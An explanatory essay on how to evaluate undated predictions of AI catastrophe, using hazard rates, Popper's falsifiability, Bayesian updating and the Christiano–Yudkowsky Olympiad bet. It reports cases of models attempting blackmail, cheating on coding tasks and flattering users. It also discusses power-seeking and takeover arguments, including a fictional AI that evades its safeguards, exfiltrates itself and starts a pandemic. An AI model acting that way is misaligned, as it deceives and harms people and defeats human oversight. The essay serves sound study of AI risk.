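# Judging arguments that AI will fail at some unstated time

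## What does it mean to predict a failure without a date?

An undated prediction is a claim that something will happen, with no deadline. A geologist who expects a fault to slip again makes one, and so does an investor who expects high share prices to fall. Some of the most influential arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) also lead to undated predictions, such as that AI systems will escape human control or that rival developers will release something unsafe. Most of these are structural arguments, which derive the outcome from lasting features of a situation, such as incentives, rather than from a particular chain of events.

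Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend the missing date. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide statements about the future into "easy calls" and "hard calls". You can safely predict that your lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn, and that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracing each molecule. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they write that they "know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous" but cannot know when it will arrive. As evidence that the date is a hard call, they cite forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who in 2021 expected the first general AI in 2049. By 2022 the forecasters expected it in 2037, and by 2023 in 2033. Yudkowsky and Soares compare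 their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have named the year of the first test.

In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the phrase "easy call" and listed the results. They include the predictions that the chess program Stockfish will beat you, that a superintelligence (an AI better than every human at almost every mental task) could defeat humanity, and that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately included one call that turned out to be wrong. When Vesna Vulović's airliner crashed in 1972, her death looked like an easy call, but she survived.

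The entries on that list are not equally well supported, because people have watched a great many lottery draws and chess games but never a superintelligence. Anyone who calls extinction an easy call is claiming that many paths lead to that one endpoint, and this claim needs a further argument. Quirk grants that artificial minds will eventually exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could win, but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to.

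### The two structural arguments

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power. An argument for catastrophe based on it needs roughly four premises. The first is that people will build AI systems that can plan well enough to overcome human resistance. The second is that some of those systems will have goals their makers did not intend. The third is that more power raises the chance of reaching almost any such goal. The fourth is that the systems will therefore seek power, to the point that humans permanently lose control.

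The other argument is about competitive pressure, the incentive for developers to take more risk because rivals may otherwise get ahead. Safety work takes time or money, or reduces capability, while the prize for being first is large, or looks large. Because no agreement binds all the rivals, the careful ones fall behind or become less careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this reasoning to the United States and China and warn of "a race to the bottom on safety practices". The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the racing developers, so far as they worry about catastrophe at all, as facing a collective action problem in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but none gains by slowing alone. By itself, this argument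 explains only why developers might be careless. An argument for catastrophe also requires an account of what careless developers might release, and instrumental convergence is the usual one.

### Settling, accumulating chance and thresholds

No premise in either argument mentions a year. But a prediction can lack a date for quite different reasons.

Sometimes a system settles into a known end state, and the details along the way hardly matter. In a glass of hot water with an ice cube in it, heat flows from the water to the ice, and almost every arrangement of the molecules leads to the same lukewarm water. Predictions like this tend to imply a rough timescale even when nobody states one. If the ice cube were still solid after an hour, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

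Sometimes a steady chance accumulates. A radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second, however long it has already lasted. The tool for such cases is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability that the event has happened by the end of the period is

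1 − e^(−*H*).

At a constant hazard of 1% a year, the summed hazard *H* reaches 1 after a century, so the probability that the event has happened by then is 63%. After a thousand years it is above 99.99%. The event is almost certain to happen eventually only because *H* grows without limit. If the hazard instead starts at 1% a year and halves every year, *H* never exceeds 2%, and the event will most likely never happen, even though every year carries some risk.

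Sometimes an event happens once a quantity crosses a threshold. A bridge that can bear forty tonnes may carry thirty-nine every day for decades and fall under forty-one. Its collapse depends on the load, not on how much time has passed. An engineer who knows the bridge's strength can be sure that a heavy enough lorry would bring it down, yet have no idea when one will come. Someone who doesn't know its strength learns from years of safe crossings only that the limit is above the heaviest load so far.

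Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the instrumental convergence argument is mainly a threshold prediction, with a settling prediction about what follows the threshold. Adler, in his review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes their description of a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when an AI that tried would succeed. Every method of control therefore has to work the first time, on a system more powerful than any its makers could safely test. The ice-cube reasoning applies after the gap. In *Resources for Part II*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one can often predict where events will end up without predicting the route, because many routes lead to the same place.

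In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares and Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued over how sharp the threshold is. Soares expects a mind's abilities to grow in jumps, because an AI that gets 90% of the way through the reasoning needed for a working nanomachine does not get 90% of the machine's effect. Carlsmith replied that word processors and aeroplanes improved gradually, and that the first powered planes flew only hundreds of feet, long before any crossed the Atlantic. If AI improves in the same way, its failures should grow along with its capability, and people should have small ones to learn from before they face a large one.

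In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the predicted end state. He separates three claims that writers often run together: that power would help agents reach many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last yields a catastrophe, and he finds that the leading arguments for it fail. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An ice cube has no such concerns to keep it from melting. Whether advanced AI systems will have concerns strong enough to stop them from disempowering humanity is the crux, meaning the question whose answer would change someone's credence in the larger claim.

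Competitive pressure looks more like a risk that accumulates with each hurried release. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives reasons for and against thinking that the total grows without limit. He would expect a frightening accident to prompt product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have not pursued human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. Corrections like these lower the hazard from year to year. But a safer method may carry an "alignment tax", an extra cost or a loss of capability that puts its developer at a disadvantage against those who don't use it. Rapid progress would also leave less time to learn from each failure. Competitive pressure can vary too. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear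 bent on racing to superintelligence.

Governments, courts and customers can all change the incentives that drive the race to the bottom. It therefore seems weaker to read the race as a process that settles at minimal safety, like ice melting in a glass with nobody trying to keep it frozen.

### What "inevitable" can mean

People on both sides of the debate use "inevitable", or words close to it, for claims of very different strength. Literally, the word means that something will happen whatever anyone does. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the magazine Reason, reads Yudkowsky and Soares this way, as claiming that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone. MIRI has at times invited this reading. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recalls that on April 1, 2022, ostensibly as a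 joke, a MIRI co-founder announced that its new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was obviously not going to solve how to align AI with human aims.

The book itself is more conditional. *Book Review*, a long and sympathetic summary, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as not knowing when the world ends "if people and countries change nothing" about how they handle AI. They treat the outcome as certain, or nearly so, unless people act. Adler also reads the book as describing a dangerous equilibrium that world leaders could still avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign for a treaty to restrict superintelligence research, which would be pointless if disaster were certain whatever people did. A conditional prediction like this can be sound even if the disaster never happens. Quirk's review gives the example of people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades. They were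 right about the dangers but underestimated humanity's ability to decide not to die.

A still milder prediction is that failure is "likely by default". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents loss of control as the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. *Book Review* accepts the book's thesis after adding "probably" before "dies". This weakens the thesis considerably, because a superintelligence that left everyone alive would then count against it without refuting it.

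Confusing these senses also makes people's probability estimates hard to compare. In the online discussion *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”*, one contributor proposes to split "p(doom)", the informal name for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe, into the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques and the probability all things considered. Suppose someone puts the conditional figure at 90% and the chance that anyone builds superintelligence under those conditions at 50%. That route to disaster then has a probability of 45%, so two people who quote 90% and 45% may hold the same view of the risk. Another participant objects that developers will have different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the real risk. According to the *List of p(doom) values* from the campaign group PauseAI,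 people who give such figures often specify no time horizon.

The claim that superintelligence is coming at all needs the same care. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique, finds that the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself in *The Coming Wave* and sometimes attributes it to outside causes. The difference matters because people can change outside causes such as funding and rivalry.

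### An argument with a date

Carlsmith, by contrast, put a date on much the same concern about power-seeking in his April 2021 report. He asked whether six claims would all be true by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. He was considering systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real-world power, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what gaining power over people would involve.

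| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% |
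| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He picked 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. He notes that the main arguments do not depend on any particular period, and that a later date would raise the probabilities. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces "by 2070" in the first premise with "in the not-too-distant future". If 2070 passes without the events Carlsmith describes, his six-part prediction will have failed, but there is no specific year by which the reworded premise would have failed.

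Even with a date, a prediction can be hard to check if its wording is loose. Carlsmith warns that his premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market, and observers could argue for years over whether a system had sought power because of a flaw in its objectives.

Soares answered Carlsmith with his own probabilities for a three-premise version of the argument. He gave 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall, where Carlsmith had 65%, 35% and 20%. Without the first premise, that people will be able to build the systems by 2070, Soares's figure is about 90% and Carlsmith's about 7%, so their disagreement is mostly not about timing. But Soares's forecast still depends partly on timing, even though he considers the outcome easy to predict. He placed most of humanity's chance of survival in having more time than he expected, and would have given much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070.

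### Credence and Bayes' rule

All these percentages are credences, the probabilities that people give to a claim. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that existential catastrophe from AI has no such reference class, so people have to estimate its probability by judgement.

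Judgement can still respond to evidence in an orderly way. Bayes' rule gives the size of the response, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a used car has a bad gearbox, which is odds of 1 to 4. Bad gearboxes grind on 60% of test drives, and sound ones on 20%. If the buyer hears grinding, the likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the buyer's estimate rises to 43%. Bad gearboxes are quiet on 40% of drives and sound ones on 80%, so if the drive is quiet, the ratio is one half, the odds fall to 1 to 8, and the estimate falls to 11%. The buyer can treat a quiet drive as evidence because they know how often bad gearboxes grind.

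An undated prediction often leaves out how probable a quiet period would be if the prediction were true. Carlsmith's date supplies part of this, since if his catastrophe comes by 2070, the probability of reaching 2071 without one is zero. Without a date, the probability of a quiet decade depends on the kind of prediction. If disaster has a constant 20% chance of striking each year, ten quiet years have a probability of only about 11%. If disaster can strike only after a threshold is crossed, and nobody has reached it, ten quiet years are what one should expect. This is partly why *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* charges that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute.

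## Can a prediction without a date be tested?

Suppose someone predicts that an AI system will one day escape human control. If one escapes next year, the prediction was right. If none has escaped by 2100, the prediction may still come true later, so no number of years without an escape can prove it wrong.

In the 1930s the philosopher of science Karl Popper analysed claims like this, which state that something of a certain kind exists, with no limit of place or time. One example is "there are white ravens". Finding one white raven would prove the statement, but nothing could disprove it, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future. The reverse is true of "all ravens are black", which a single white raven would refute but no number of black ones could prove. Popper compared laws of nature to prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines,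 so building one would refute the law.

Popper counted a claim as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, which excluded bare claims of existence. Some philosophers of his time asked instead whether observation could in principle verify a claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, one of his objections was that their test would admit statements like "unicorns exist". He also gave the example of a claim that some sequence of Latin couplets makes the Devil appear if someone recites it in the right way at the right time and place. No number of failed recitals would refute this claim, though a single success would prove it.

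Yudkowsky and Soares's argument combines both logical forms. Their forecast that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", as Kraus quotes them, is an existential claim without a date. But the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a universal claim. A single superintelligence that left people alive would refute it, at least if its makers had used something like today's methods, so the thesis is falsifiable in Popper's sense. However, the only direct test is to build a superintelligence, and nobody would survive to record the result if the thesis is true.

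Testing therefore has to start with the premises and what they imply about weaker systems. Popper described a case from chemistry where this worked. Taken alone, the claim "an element with atomic number 72 exists" is also one that no failed search could refute. Chemists searched for the element, hafnium, in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. Bohr's theory made general claims that could turn out wrong, and it gave chemists something definite to look for.

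For AI, the general claims concern, for example, whether developers can foresee a system's goals from its training and whether new abilities arrive in jumps. Refuting one of these premises would remove one reason for expecting disaster, but it would not prove that AI is safe, since disaster might come by another route.

Most of the disagreement is also about the premises. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series, into their premises. On existential risk, they collected 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Speakers on opposite sides mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts, and seldom about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree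 about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how quickly AI will gain capability and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only what people said on one podcast, and the language models had to fill in many premises that speakers left unstated. Still, if it is roughly right, more facts about today's AI will settle little unless someone also shows which side's premises made those facts more likely.

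### The charge of unfalsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that evidence supports. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But Yudkowsky and Soares have a view about how current training methods shape an AI's motives, and developers have already used those methods to make many AIs. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this view is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has consequences only for future superintelligences.

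Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu looked for such evidence in the book's main chapter on why AIs would end up with the wrong goals. They found a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and almost no empirical research. They also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares have handled surprises. The two wrote about AI alignment well before language models appeared. According to the essay, they foresaw neither these models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and later said their theories had always been compatible with both.

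Yudkowsky and Soares cite some evidence in their book's online supplement. Their list includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, an earlier Claude model regularly cheating on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users excessively after an update. They write that one would expect such cases if AIs had "alien drives", but not if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that everything on the list is recognisably human and rare.

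By citing these cases, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the behaviour of present systems bears on their theory. They must then also accept that better behaviour would have counted against it. This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose someone has a credence of 50% in the alien-drives theory and expects, with a probability of 40%, to see cases like those on the list. If seeing them would raise the credence to 65%, not seeing them must lower it to 40%, because the two possible results have to average out at the starting point:

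0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%.

If evidence made someone more confident in a view, other evidence could have made them less confident, whether or not they said so at the time.

The essay has a difficulty of its own. It says that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "would most naturally predict" that they should. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and is doing badly. If it has no consequences for present models, it is untestable, but then their friendly behaviour doesn't count against it either. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu can make both complaints only because nobody fixed in advance which observations would count. (How much friendly behaviour should count is a separate question, since developers train chatbots to seem friendly.)

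The "human drives" alternative also fits almost any misbehaviour by an AI, because humans have lied, cheated, murdered and conquered. Neither side had said beforehand how an alien drive would look different from a human one, so both could cite the same list of misbehaviour as evidence.

### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky usually answers this charge with the reasoning behind his "easy calls", that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. This is sometimes true. A chemist can often calculate the equilibrium a reaction will reach, although the short-lived compounds along the way are hard to observe. A beginner who plays Stockfish can predict the loss but not the moves. Leonardo da Vinci saw birds flying and guessed that people would fly too, centuries before anyone built a machine that worked. Early designers were right that people would fly but wrong about how, since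 engineers later abandoned their birdlike wings.

Critics answer that a good prediction of an endpoint usually brings some predictions about the path with it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth has calculated its orbit, so can say where telescopes should find it next month. If it isn't there, the forecast of an impact is wrong. Forecasters cannot predict the weather two months ahead, but their climate projections for 2100 also cover 2040 and 2070. People who predicted that COVID-19 would infect millions within five months also had a figure for the second month. A reader can fairly ask for the earlier observations that follow from the theory itself, but not for unrelated details such as the asteroid's colour.

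The chemist and the chess player already meet this demand because many earlier reactions and games support their forecasts. No such record exists for superintelligence, so someone has to show that AI development has a predictable end state and that everyone is dead in that state.

Leonardo's reasoning comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares need, because he had never seen a flying machine. He knew from birds that flight was physically possible. We likewise know from human brains that intelligence is possible, and it would be odd if evolution had happened to reach the maximum. This is a good reason to think that people could build something much cleverer than themselves, but we cannot infer from it what such a thing would do.

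The chess comparison assumes two players with opposed aims and rules that define winning. But all of humanity may not be on one side and all AIs on the other, and the AIs may not want to win. They might also "win" by becoming richer than people, which is very different from killing them.

The game might also start before AI is unbeatable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* compares future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which cannot take over the world. The paper expects AIs to spend time in this middle range, where people can see failures and correct them. Kraus finds that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs too powerful to stop. He suggests that they may be assuming a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. People can look for such leaps in existing AI systems, which makes the dispute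 over endpoints easier to investigate.

Defenders of the catastrophe argument also reply that a theory is untestable only relative to a rival. Suppose the rival theory is that ordinary engineering will keep AI safe. If both theories predict the same chatbots, minor accidents and rising test scores until AI becomes powerful enough to take over, then each of those observations has a likelihood ratio of 1. The optimists' theory is then as untested as the pessimists', and it is unfair to criticize only one of them for this.

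This is correct, but a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and they may not have been even to begin with. A critic might base the initial odds on the long record of technologies that people made safer through use, while a defender might base them on the fact that none of those technologies could outthink its makers. Much of the disagreement about AI risk may come from this difference in initial odds, in which case no observation made before the danger arrives would resolve it.

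In practice, the two theories do not seem so evenly matched. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu say that AI companies can keep making their systems safer by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them, and they point to the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Any new model could provide evidence against this claim. If developers found that more capable systems were harder to correct, the optimists would have to explain why.

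By Popper's standard, the optimistic claim is also more testable than the pessimistic one, though not more probable. A single event would refute "no AI will ever take control from humans", but no period without such an event, however long, can refute "some AI eventually will". Popper's standard is so strict that even a 90% forecast fails it, since the forecast doesn't logically exclude any outcome. Evidence usually changes people's credences by degrees, so even the undated claim can become somewhat less credible as time passes.

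### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to find where he and Yudkowsky would make different predictions about the near future. He offered to bet on almost anything in AI, science or technology. Both men thought AI might end the world, but Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until a sudden end, and Christiano's as smooth growth all the way to the end. Yudkowsky also pointed out that it was hard to find a bet because both of them would mostly extend existing trends for the next few years.

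Christiano thought this held Yudkowsky to too low a standard. Christiano based his view of advanced AI on the same beliefs he used to forecast ordinary events, so he expected to forecast those events better than Yudkowsky too. He also argued that if they really agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky should not later treat those years as a vindication.

Yudkowsky then named some outcomes he thought more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. These included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the high salaries either, and thought spending on that scale would come only after humanity had faced the main danger. He was willing to bet on economic growth, but the terms were awkward because Yudkowsky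 could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. Christiano suggested paying out early if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. They also looked for events Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, and found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

They did find one question with a deadline. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which the best school-age mathematicians attempt six very hard problems, and the two men disagreed about how soon an AI could win a gold medal. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to the harder feat of solving the most difficult problem, and he wrote a rule to identify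 that problem in advance.

The 4% figure can cause confusion because Christiano had earlier used it for something else. He had put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 at less than 4%, then raised it after looking at actual Olympiad problems and medal thresholds and seeing how easy some of the problems were. He later explained this change on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, adding that the two men had sometimes referred to "the end of 2025" and sometimes to the 2025 Olympiad, which takes place in July. For gold, the right comparison is 8% against 16%.

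The result came at the last contest in the period. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced that a Google DeepMind system had reached gold, as about 8% of human contestants do. OpenAI had announced the same achievement two days earlier. Willison, in a blog post with the same title as Luong and Lockhart's, noted that both systems scored 35 points out of 42. They solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which the organisers intend to be the hardest. Christiano confirmed that the gold forecast had come true. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved a perfect score in July 2026, after Christiano's forecast period had ended.

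Yudkowsky came out ahead, by an amount Christiano had worked out beforehand. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2. Someone who had trusted the two men equally on this subject should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. He would have needed about eight such results, from independent forecasts, to gain as much as Yudkowsky did from one.

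Even the factor of 2 may be too large. A reader objected to it on those grounds, and Christiano largely agreed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question for long. Christiano also believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability higher than 16%, so the result does little to distinguish Yudkowsky's theory from ordinary opinion among researchers. Neither man had expected a gold medal, and even Yudkowsky, at 16%, thought it about five times more likely that there would be none.

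Christiano had also written down how he would change his views if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise from modest to overwhelming abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. He expected to learn much less about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people compete, because few had yet invested in AI that proves theorems.

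None of these lessons concerns what goals an AI would have. An AI is about equally likely to win a medal in mathematics whether or not advanced systems will later seek power, so the likelihood ratio for that premise is close to 1. The result affects the case for catastrophe mainly through speed, because people will have less time to notice and correct mistakes if powerful AI comes sooner and more suddenly. That connection depends on several further premises, which the Olympiad did not test. After the 2025 result, one participant in the discussion wrote that they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

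### Making an undated argument testable

Christiano and Yudkowsky had difficulty partly because they were arguing about how the world would look just before it ended. But people who make undated arguments could do more to make their arguments testable, even if they have no idea when AI will reach a given level.

Forecasters can replace the date with a condition. Someone might predict that within two years of the first AI system that can run a company unaided, at least one such system will copy itself onto computers that its owners do not control. This forecast applies whether the first such system appears in 2027 or 2057. If two years then pass without such a copy, the forecaster can no longer claim to have been wrong only about the timing. A condition is useful if people can recognise that it has been met while they are still safe. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis contains a condition, that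 somebody builds a superintelligence, but observers might not agree that this had happened until it was too late.

A prediction without a date can also state an order of events. Yudkowsky, for example, doubted that the world economy would double in four years before the world ended, so one such doubling would have gone against his expectations. The book gives a much more detailed sequence in its story of an AI named Sable. As Kraus summarises it, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the time it finishes training. It then gets around its safety measures, steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. A different course of events would hardly count against the book's thesis, because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story to make the danger concrete and think many other routes lead to the same end.

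People who predict that AI will fail at some unstated time have a good reason not to rest their case on one story. If a story has five stages, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 33% chance of happening. A forecaster who is confident of the outcome would be foolish to bet on every detail of how it comes about. It is better to look for observable stages that every path to the outcome must pass through. If there are none, the forecaster should say so, because no early observation should then make anyone more confident in the prediction.

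Finally, they can name a result that would show they are wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares write that there will be no "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers intend, what they actually train an AI to do, and what it ends up wanting. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expect the relationship to be fairly close. They compare an AI to a person raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, who will very probably come to condemn it too. The two sides could run an experiment in which one team trains a set of models, and another studies the training data and writes down how each model will behave in situations unlike those in its training. It would count against Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu if the second team did no better than chance, and against Yudkowsky and Soares if it was right nearly every time.

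Their claim is about the preferences of a "mature" AI, so they could still reject the result by saying that the models in the experiment were not mature. To prevent this, they would have to say beforehand how capable a model must be for the claim to apply. Both sides would also have to say how much a given result would change their minds, since a single experiment is unlikely to refute either view completely. Christiano did this for the Olympiad, publishing his figures of 40% and 50% in early 2022, more than three years before the result.

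## How much should uneventful years count against the argument?

Waiting for an undated prediction to come true is much like searching a desk for a letter that may not be there, with quiet years in place of empty drawers. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, used the following problem to study how people reason when a search keeps failing. An assistant is supposed to put his employer's letters in a desk with eight drawers. He does so 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the letter somewhere else. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any drawer. The employer needs one of the letters, opens four drawers and finds them all empty. How probable is it now that the letter is in the desk?

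The easiest solution is to imagine ten equally likely places for the letter, eight in the desk and two outside it. After *n* empty drawers, 10 − *n* places remain, and 8 − *n* of them are in the desk. The probability that the letter is in the desk is therefore (8 − *n*)/(10 − *n*), and the probability that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − *n*).

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
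|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

So the employer should gradually come to think it less likely that the desk holds the item at all, but more likely that the next drawer does. Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might telephone between ten and eleven. By half past ten, the geneticist was right to think the call less likely to come at all, and also right to be more nervous about putting the next bottle of fruit flies to sleep, in case the telephone rang while he was examining them.

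Few people work this out unaided. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students in Massachusetts versions of the desk problem and a similar problem about a late bus that might have stopped running. None got all three probabilities right. The overall probability should fall, while the probability for the next drawer or the next five minutes should rise. Thirty-five students got the first direction right, 27 got the second, and 12 got both.

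In two-thirds of the answers, students held some number fixed. Some kept the overall figure at 80% however many drawers were empty. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" wrote one. Others took off ten points for each empty drawer, which gives 70%, 40% and 10% after one, four and seven empty drawers. The right answers are 78%, 67% and 33%. All the students had taken some introductory statistics, and Falk and colleagues suspect they had learned too well that a coin's past tosses don't affect the next one. That is true of a coin known to be fair, but an empty drawer gives the employer information about where the letter is.

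When a prediction of disaster has no date, it is a mistake to be as sure of it after forty quiet years as at the start. It is also a mistake to lower its probability by the same amount for every quiet year, because that leads people to give up on the prediction too soon.

Most undated predictions have no equivalent of the desk's last drawer. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and may open the same one twice. After seven random looks without finding her letter, the probability that it is in the desk is still 61%, and her chance of finding it on the next look has fallen from 10% to just under 8%. Waiting for an event with a constant hazard rate is like her search, because a quiet year does not use up one of a limited number of years in which the event could happen. "It has been quiet for so long that it must be about to happen"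 is good reasoning only if there is a deadline, as in Carlsmith's prediction for 2070, or if the hazard is growing for some other reason.

### A formula for quiet years

The same reasoning works for any wait. Let *p* be someone's credence in a claim at the start, and let *S* be the survival probability: the probability that nothing will have happened by now if the claim is true. Suppose that if the claim is false, nothing will ever happen. The quiet period then has a likelihood ratio of *S* divided by 1, and by Bayes' rule the credence becomes

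*pS* / (1 − *p* + *pS*).

For the desk after four empty drawers, *p* is 0.8 and *S* is one half, which gives 67% as before. Doctors face the same problem with a patient whose cancer has not come back. Each year without a relapse makes it more likely that the cancer will never return. Statisticians call the share of cases in which the event never happens the "cure fraction", a term that *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) also uses in a review of how long people can live.

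Suppose someone is 80% confident that AI will cause a particular kind of disaster, and thinks that, if so, the hazard rate is 5% a year. If they are right, the probability that the disaster hasn't happened after *t* years is e^(−0.05*t*), which is 61% after ten years and 14% after forty. Ten years without the disaster should therefore lower their confidence from 80% to about 71%, and forty should lower it to about 35%.

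These figures depend heavily on the starting probability. Someone who began at 99% would still be at 93% after the same forty years. A person who starts out nearly certain can therefore update correctly through uneventful decades and change their mind only a little. Any error is in the 99%, which they need to defend with other evidence.

The formula also assumes that the disaster cannot happen if the claim is false. This is often too simple, since an AI system might cause a disaster through an ordinary software fault even if the structural argument is wrong. If the hazard rate in that case were 1% a year, ten quiet years would be slightly weaker evidence against the claim, and the credence would fall to 73% instead of 71%.

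### Moving the date back

Most people who make an undated prediction do not have a single hazard rate in mind. Suppose someone divides the 80% equally between a fast version of the claim, with an average wait of five years, and a slow version, with an average wait of fifty. These waits correspond to hazard rates of 20% and 2% a year.

| | At the start | After 10 quiet years | After 30 quiet years |
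|---|---|---|---|
| Fast version is true | 40.0% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Slow version is true | 40.0% | 56.3% | 52.2% |
| Claim is false | 20.0% | 34.4% | 47.6% |
| Disaster within the next 10 years | 41.8% | 18.3% | 9.7% |

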